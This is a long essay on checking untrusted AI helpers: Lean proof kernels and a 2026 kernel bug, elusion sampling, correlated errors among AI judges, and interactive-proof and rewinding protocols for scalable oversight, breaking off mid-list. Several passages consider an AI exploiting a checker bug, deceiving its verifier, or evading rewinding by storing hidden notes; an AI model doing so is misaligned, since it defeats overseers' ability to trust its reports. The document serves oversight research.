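The problem of checking the checker most obviously recurs with the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda both accepted it.

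*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the proof put an expression there that exploited a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

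In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down, and would rather have a simpler kernel with less to go wrong. But de Moura reports that an AI then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. So independent checking was useful, though one of the checkers was out of date when the false disproof appeared.

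Lean's developers have since made the checking harder to fool. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so the regress has not quite disappeared. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could also make its answers wrong. The developers therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language with a different compiler, and proved that it follows the same checking method. As in Wheeler's defence, both compilers are unlikely to have the same fault.

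The fear behind this work is that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI do this without being asked.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels in his check accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron. The shorter proof should be easier to study, but mathematicians already had good reason to believe the theorem. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright.

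In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, calls believing a result because Lean verified it "basically an appeal to authority". This fairly describes most people's position, since few will run the checks. But someone who doubts the authorities can download the proof and run several checkers on it, or write another checker. The director has no comparable way to check her helper's report that it searched the archive and found nothing.

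### What a person still has to read

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The example's code compiles, but its statement is false because it allows "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³.

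Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only 19 lines of statements that a person has to read for the Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems that Alpöge released with it. The count is 24 with the list of axioms, the basic assumptions the proof is allowed to use. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definitions of the terms in those lines, which experts have examined.

Even a one-line formal statement can be easy to get wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition supplies an arbitrary one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), who describe the definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, realised that if this value had been zero, their first version of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is not zero, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

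Other theorems require far more reading. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's guide mentions no one who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Sometimes the formal code doesn't state a paper's main result at all. This was true of about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main result.

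Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written argument into Lean may change the argument to make it compile. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers can't assume that every step of the written version is sound.

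Most decisions made from data can't be written as a statement that a proof kernel could check. The agency could write its income rule in Lean and prove that the system applies it correctly to every possible file. But "this disability seriously limits the applicant's work" has no formal definition, and people settle it by judgment. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) draws a similar distinction in university mathematics, between limited checks that take little effort and checks that demand nearly as much skill as doing the work.

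A helper could also prove that no two files list the same child's identity number at different addresses. But like a database search, the proof would cover only the kind of contradiction someone had thought to define. Any proof about the files starts from what they contain, so the system could follow every rule correctly and still pay someone because of a forged payslip.

### Software independence in voting

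Election officials also depend on software that they can't fully check. In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The software can still have bugs, and an intruder can still tamper with it, as long as people can discover any wrong result it causes.

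A machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test, because altered software could record a vote for the wrong candidate and leave no other record to check it against. Paper ballots that voters mark and a scanner counts can pass, because auditors can compare a sample of the ballots with the count. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. With either kind of system, fraud can still go undetected if nobody makes the comparison.

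The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis plays a similar role to the paper ballots. Claude could have made mistakes or tried to deceive people, but other programs could check the proof without relying on Claude.

The agency could move closer to software independence by sending every applicant a letter with the income, household and health details behind the decision. Each of the ten million applicants would then compare one letter with their own papers, and someone whose income an intruder had inflated would have good reason to complain. But the letters would not reveal that two parents had claimed the same child, because each parent's letter would match what that parent had told the agency.

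## Helpers that search, sort, summarise and judge

The agency needs a helper that can compare files to find the two parents. How much of the helper's answer the director can check depends on what it gives her. Most helpers produce one of four kinds of output, which the table lists in order of how much she has to accept without seeing it herself.

| Output | Example at the agency | What the director accepts unseen |
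|---|---|---|
| Pointer | "These two files name the same child." | That no other files matter |
| Ranking | A million denials, sorted by how likely each is to be wrong | That few wrong denials are near the bottom |
| Summary | "Most disputed denials concern housing costs." | That the description fits the files and omits nothing important |
| Verdict | "This denial is correct." | The whole judgment |

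### Pointers

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for OLMo, a language model whose training text is public. The tool finds passages in OLMo's answers that also appear word for word in the training text. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

The search is fast because the researchers built a sorted index of the training text in advance. It lists every position in the text in dictionary order of the words that follow it, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, like people with the same surname in a phone book. By repeatedly halving the list, a computer can find a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 steps. If the phrase isn't in the text, the search ends between the two entries that would have surrounded it.

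OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at each position in the answer. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens, favouring long passages with unusual words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and lists those most similar to the whole conversation first.

In one example, OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle dated from the 1962 World's Fair. A user could click on the highlighted words, open a document that contained them and find the web address it came from, but she would still have to judge whether the page was reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match neither supports the statement nor shows that the document caused OLMo to make it. In an early version of the tool, an expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the first one shown averaged 1.9. An irrelevant document wastes a minute or two, but the user can tell that it is irrelevant as soon as she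 reads it.

She won't find out about a document that the tool failed to show. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming variables and functions. It did well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments of more than 15, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones, which many unrelated documents share.

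### Rankings

Lawyers can estimate what a search has missed by sampling the documents it did not return. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron reported using such sampling to check lawyers' keyword searches of about 40,000 documents. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and believed they were getting them, but they were finding only about 20%. One reason was that people who wrote about an accident often called it something like an "incident" or a "situation".

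Many lawyers now use software that ranks documents by relevance. They mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from these examples how to score the rest. The lawyers read from the top of the list until relevant documents become scarce, then discard the remainder. In a check called an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

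Suppose that lawyers with a million documents read 100,000 and discard the other 900,000. They draw 1,500 of the discarded documents at random and find that three, or 0.2%, are relevant, which suggests that they have missed about 1,800. But another sample might easily have contained one relevant document or five, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 370 missed documents to about 5,250. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1,800 missed documents.

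A rate of 0.2% means little without the number of relevant documents the lawyers found. If they found 10,000, they probably have about 85% of the relevant documents, with a confidence interval of 66% to 96%. If they found only 1,000, they probably have about 36%.

The elusion test works even if nobody understands the ranking, as long as the lawyers draw the sample themselves from the complete pile and can recognise a relevant document. If a faulty or dishonest program pushed tens of thousands of relevant documents to the bottom, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. But if the program buried a single decisive email, a sample of 1,500 would have only one chance in 600 of including it.

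The agency could use the same method. Its 20 reviewers can read 240,000 denials a year. If they picked them at random, they would leave about 15,200 of the 20,000 wrong ones unread. Suppose instead that a helper ranks the million denials, the reviewers read the top 240,000, and the director spends her 80 hours on 480 random denials from the other 760,000. If she would recognise a wrong denial and finds none, she can be 95% confident, without having to trust the helper, that fewer than 4,750 wrong denials remain unread.

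### Summaries

Anthropic uses its Claude models to describe what people do with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the system works:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar summaries, and an algorithm groups the ones that are close together.
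3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81. At that price, the agency could summarise 10 million files of the same length for less than $5,000.

When staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The researchers also had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations,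 which made the test data worse. Because Claude also wrote the summaries, real conversations might be harder to sort than these test conversations.

Clio can find some patterns across conversations that a person reading one conversation at a time would miss. It once grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them. Clio's summary was useful here because staff could trace it back to the accounts and check it.

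To protect privacy, Clio ordinarily shows analysts only groups of conversations, discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and removes descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

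A thousand doctored payslips at the agency might be scattered across hundreds of groups with titles such as "seasonal workers with rent arrears". The director could read every title and learn a lot about the applicants without suspecting that any payslips were forged.

Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, does a similar job for transcripts of AI agents' work. *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* notes that a transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. A transcript of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, would take more than ten hours to read. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes how Docent turns a rough description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), into detailed criteria. The user can read and correct these before the search begins.

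According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model can then apply the criteria to each transcript separately, and a later step groups the results. As with the caseworkers' 50-word summaries, the notes on two transcripts can reveal a contradiction only if both sets of notes mention the relevant detail.

The user can open the plan to see how Docent interpreted her instructions. But Transluce warns in its documentation that each step can cite only the items it received directly. If the last step received only notes, its citations lead to the notes, and the user has to trace the notes back to the transcripts.

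UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises researchers who scan transcripts automatically to validate a subset of the results. Checking the transcripts that the scanner flagged reveals false alarms, but to find out what it missed, researchers also have to read some that it didn't flag, as lawyers do in an elusion test.

### Verdicts

When a helper gives a verdict, a person can check it only by doing some of the work again. Early experiments gave mixed results. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants did better with an unreliable assistant than without one. In an experiment that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2024, people checked factual claims faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, and about as accurately overall, but many believed the explanations when they were wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*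 warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work to show people who were judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone averaged 75.1%.

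The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Separate groups of people then rated the difficult sentences with different kinds of help. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a significant gain. People who saw only this material did better than unassisted people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the AI was right,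 but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

In a further experiment, people given quotations raised the combined system's overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, unassisted people averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

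At 91.3% accuracy, the system still got about 167 sentences wrong. Roughly 125 of these were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident. Jain and colleagues found a good way to choose which sentences people should check, but someone would still have to check a sample of the confident answers to learn how often they were wrong.

Verdicts are harder to test when experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair was preferred by experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing by coin toss would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model's result is weak evidence of skill. One reader on the forum LessWrong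 doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

A helper's verdict can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' opinions of research proposals with experts' judgments. With a standard prompt, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If the agency used such a helper with the standard prompt, reviewers would never see it object to a correct decision, but the helper would approve nearly all the wrong ones.

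### Several helpers at once

An agency whose helper misses 10% of wrong denials could add two more helpers with the same miss rate. If all three made their mistakes independently, they would all miss the same wrong denial 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. Of 20,000 wrong denials, 20 would get past all three, compared with 2,000 for one helper. But if all three missed the same denials, 2,000 would still get through.

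Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two helpers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When the misses are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Two independent helpers that each miss 10% would both miss 1%, or 200 of the agency's 20,000 wrong denials. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss about 4.2%, or 850.

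Measured correlations between models' errors are often that high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average; random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

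Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To work out how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges the panel had, the same correlation would keep it below 2.6. By comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth about four to six votes on the three sets of questions tested.

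Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably disagree with the majority. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges together provided only as much information as about 2.7 independent votes. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Shared errors also make models poor judges of one another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

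Using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily avoid this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

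### Reducing shared errors

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, and each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies.

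Reducing the correlation between two checkers' errors may not prevent many mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge whether a claim was true from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

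Making the helpers more accurate could help more than making their mistakes less correlated. If the agency's two helpers each missed 10% of wrong denials, reducing the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the number that both missed from about 850 to 670. Halving each helper's miss rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would cut it to about 390. However, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so the agency might not get the full benefit. In Kohli's tests, asking models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

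The director can detect some shared errors without knowing any right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each helper about a claim and its opposite separately. If a helper accepts both "this applicant's income is below the limit" and "this applicant's income is at or above the limit", one of its answers must be wrong. If two helpers both do this, the director can prove they share an error without opening the file. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove at least 11% false.

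Disagreements can also show people which answers to check. Kohli's judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If people had correctly answered the other 681, only those 29 errors would have remained, compared with 280 under a majority vote. But if the agency's helpers disagreed that often, its reviewers would have to read about 680,000 denials, nearly three times as many as they can manage.

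Helpers that read the same records can also make the same error when the records are wrong. If a forged payslip looks genuine, ten helpers from ten companies may all accept it. One helper that compares payslips with the employers' own records could catch the forgery, even if it runs on the same model as the others.

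## Checking one untrusted helper by interactive proof

The agency could question the helper it has instead of adding more. The answer "no two files contradict each other" gives the director nothing to check, but if it is false, the helper may find some follow-up questions hard to answer without getting caught. An interactive proof is a set of rules for this kind of questioning. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. They exchange messages, with the verifier choosing some of her questions at random, and then she accepts or rejects the claim.

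Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s. An interactive proof must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules will convince the verifier, at least with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability that is known in advance.

Soundness covers every possible prover, including one far more capable than the verifier. This is a stronger guarantee than a good test record because it still holds if the prover behaves differently when tested.

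### One wrong number in a million

The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a helper claims that the product of A and B is C. The verifier can check this as follows:

1. Choose a random list, t, of 1,000 zeros and ones.
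2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

This takes about three million multiplications. If C is correct, the lists always match. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time. Suppose one of the million numbers in C is too large by 7. If this is the only error, the lists differ by 7 when t has a one in the matching position and agree when it has a zero. Other errors in C might cancel this one out, but switching that digit of t still changes the difference by 7, so the lists can match for at most one of the digit's two values.

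A wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing all 20 rounds with fresh random lists. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to multiply the matrices. The helper must hand over C before the verifier chooses the lists, because otherwise the helper could choose errors that would pass the check.

Random checks are much less useful for a conference schedule, an example discussed in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). Suppose the schedule must meet 1,000 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it breaks one of them. If the organiser picks requirements at random, with repeats possible, she needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding the broken one. Without repeats, she still needs 950. Checking the whole list takes 1,000 and is certain to find it.

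The matrix and the schedule each contain one error. Every calculation in Freivalds' check uses all the numbers in C, so one wrong number changes the result for half of the possible questions. But a check of the schedule looks at only one requirement, so only one of the 1,000 possible questions reveals the conflict. An interactive proof saves work when it can spread the effect of one error across many questions.

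### Proving that something is absent

Computer scientists can do the same for a very wide range of claims. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it would take an impractically long time. Interactive proofs can therefore check claims that something is absent, which usually have no short certificate.

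The sumcheck protocol is a central tool. Suppose a helper says that no two entries in a list break a certain rule. The number of violations is a sum with one term for each pair, equal to 1 if the pair breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The protocol replaces these terms with a polynomial that has the same values for real pairs but also has values at points in between. The helper states the total and sends a simpler polynomial that shows how the total depends on one variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values add up to the stated total, then asks the helper to justify its value at a random point.

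If the total is false, the simpler polynomial must be false too. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the value at the random number is almost certainly false as well. The helper then has to defend that value in the next round, and this repeats for each variable. The last claim is about the value at a single point, which the verifier can calculate herself. Her computer may have to read the list once to do this, but it doesn't have to compare every pair.

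### Checking what a machine has learned

In these examples, the verifier has all the data. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues asked what she can do with only a small sample in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). A prover studies many labelled examples and proposes a hypothesis, a rule for predicting the labels of new ones. The verifier wants to know whether the rule is nearly as accurate as the best one of its kind.

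She can easily measure the rule's error rate because, as with the director's sample of denials, the number of examples she needs doesn't depend on how complicated the rule is. But if the rule is wrong 15% of the time, she can't tell from the error rate alone whether a better rule exists. To find out by herself, she might need as many examples as the prover used.

The prover can help by showing that every rule of the same kind makes mistakes. Suppose a housing department predicts that tenants will fall behind on rent if it takes more than a certain share of their income. The prover points to two groups:

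- 15% of tenants pay less than 30% of their income in rent and fell behind.
- Another 15% pay more than 40% and did not fall behind.

A cut-off low enough to be right about anyone in the low-rent group is wrong about everyone in the high-rent group. So every cut-off is wrong about at least 15% of tenants, and none can do better than a rule with a 15% error rate. The verifier needs only a small sample to check that the groups are as large as the prover says.

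Goldwasser and colleagues extended this method to rules made of d separate cut-offs, each for its own range of values. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d for learning a good rule and to √d for checking one. With 10,000 cut-offs, that means 10,000 examples for learning and 100 for checking, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Checking needs fewer examples because it tests the sizes of all the groups together instead of one at a time, using a statistical test of whether a sample matches a stated distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, verifying learned rules is closely related to a version of this test.

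The guarantee for these rules is somewhat loose, since the accepted rule may make up to twice as many errors as the best one, plus a small margin. But learning a rule to this standard still takes about d examples, so the looseness does not explain the saving.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a family of rules for which the verifier needs about as many examples as a learner does, whatever data the prover has. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that a small, fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any family of rules if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. Real helpers have limited computing power, so this result is mainly of theoretical interest.

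A more practical limit is that the verifier needs a sample she can trust. A company could use cryptography to prove that it trained a model as promised, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof wouldn't reveal whether the training data were skewed. Testing the finished model on the customer's own examples could reveal a skew, as long as the customer had labelled them correctly.

### When the answers come from people

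In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. It can represent a judgment that has no formula, such as a caseworker's view of a disability claim, or a database such as the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training an AI to write long legal contracts. A lawyer can judge any passage, but paying a lawyer to read every contract in full would cost too much.

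The sumcheck protocol fails here at its last step, which requires a value at a point between real files. A formula has a value there, but a caseworker can't give an opinion on a file that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues show that a proof can work if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier then has to consult it only once. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts must then calculate its value at a random point, which generally means going through the whole database.

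Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no protocol can handle every oracle. Chen and colleagues explain why with a computation whose result depends on all of its oracle's answers. If the answers follow no pattern, a prover can change a single one and get the opposite result. The verifier can't rule this out without checking every answer, so she saves no work.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is ε, a prover defending a false output must answer more than a fraction ε of the questions falsely, and the verifier can find a false answer by checking about 3/ε questions chosen at random.

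They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgment wouldn't mean much. They also suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which would protect the result from careless mistakes by individuals. But it wouldn't help much with a claim that depends on a single file. If three caseworkers judged each of 10 million files, two changed answers out of 30 million could still reverse the result.

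### Returning the prover to an earlier state

When oracle answers feed into a long calculation, the verifier must not only check a few of them but also know that the calculation is correct and that the prover hasn't changed its answers to suit her questions. Chen and colleagues have one protocol that uses cryptography to stop the prover from changing its answers. Their other protocols, for robust computations, don't need cryptography, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the calculation.

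Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that an AI model is a program. If the verifier controls the computer it runs on, she can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model then has no memory of the earlier question. Their protocol works like this:

1. The prover carries out the calculation and records every oracle answer and every intermediate result.
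2. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places. It keeps the encoded record, and the verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each question. She uses them to check that the claimed output follows from the recorded oracle answers.
4. She picks some of the oracle questions at random and, with the prover's help, recovers each question and its recorded answer.
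5. She puts those questions to the oracle herself, and accepts only if every answer matches.

The code does the same job as the random list in Freivalds' check. A checker could easily miss one faulty step in a record, but the encoded version of that record differs from every valid encoding in many places. The code spreads out errors in the calculation but not in the oracle answers, so the protocol needs the computation to be robust.

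Restoring the state stops the prover from adapting, just as a lying witness who forgot each question before hearing the next couldn't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Each answer would have to come from a story fixed in advance. But Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An agency using a helper over the internet would have to rely on the company running it to restore everything.

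The protocol doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, which may become more important as AI improves at mathematics. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that, if correct, would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. They would also lead to a theoretically faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's encryption.

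The test of the protocol used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The oracle was a simple classifier that received only six pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation queried it on many different sets of six pixels from the same image and reported whether a majority of the answers favoured a particular digit. The number of queries ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶).

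The verifier consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed as the computation grew because robustness stayed close to 30% at every size. If more than 30% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that 80 random checks miss all of them is less than 0.7⁸⁰, or one in two trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier asked 840,000 times fewer questions than someone repeating the work would have.

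The savings in computing time were smaller. The verifier was faster than direct calculation only above about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The prover needed about 60 times as long as direct calculation. However, the oracle's answers came from a table that the computer could read almost instantly. If each answer came from a person, the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time.

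Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't need a prover, because a random sample of about the same size would have been enough to estimate the majority. They also chose images for which the computation was robust. The protocol is useful when a computation does something more complicated with the oracle's answers or uses earlier answers to choose later questions. They haven't yet tested it on such a computation.

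### Which of the agency's claims are robust

The claim "fewer than 2% of denials are wrong" is more robust the further the true rate is from 2%. Suppose the oracle is a caseworker who reads a denial and decides whether it was right. If 3% of the million denials are wrong, a helper would have to mislabel more than 10,000 of them, or 1%, to show a rate below 2%. The director could check 300 random labels in 50 hours and have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If the true rate were 2.01%, the helper would have to mislabel only about 100 denials, and the director would need to check about 30,000 labels for the same chance of finding one.

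Even an honest helper could fail the director's checks. Guan and colleagues' protocol lets the helper consult the oracle about every question, but at the agency this would require caseworkers to read all one million denials, which is the work the director is trying to avoid. A real helper would instead have to predict the caseworkers' decisions. If its predictions differed from their decisions in only 1% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks, even if the claim was true. The director could allow a few disagreements, as election auditors do, but she would then have to check more files for the same confidence.

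The claim "No file was altered" isn't robust, because one altered file among 10 million makes it false. If the only way to check a payslip is to ask the employer, the director would have to ask about nearly all of them. A cryptographic fingerprint can detect later changes with much less work because, as in Freivalds' check, its value depends on every character in the archive. But it can't show whether the employer would confirm a payslip.

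The claim "No two files contradict each other" isn't robust either if a person has to judge each pair. With 500 contradictory pairs among 50 trillion, a helper could hide them all by answering one question in 100 billion falsely. The director would have to check 300 billion pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one, just as she would without a helper. If "contradiction" has a precise definition, such as two files that list the same child's identity number at different addresses, an ordinary interactive proof can establish the claim without human judgment. The proof would miss any contradiction outside the definition.

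### When the person checking makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues count the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as a verifier who might get a check wrong. Their model uses three numbers:

- q is the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For Freivalds' check, it is one half.
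- c is the smallest chance that she carries out a check correctly.
- a is the smallest chance that an honest helper gives an adequate reply.

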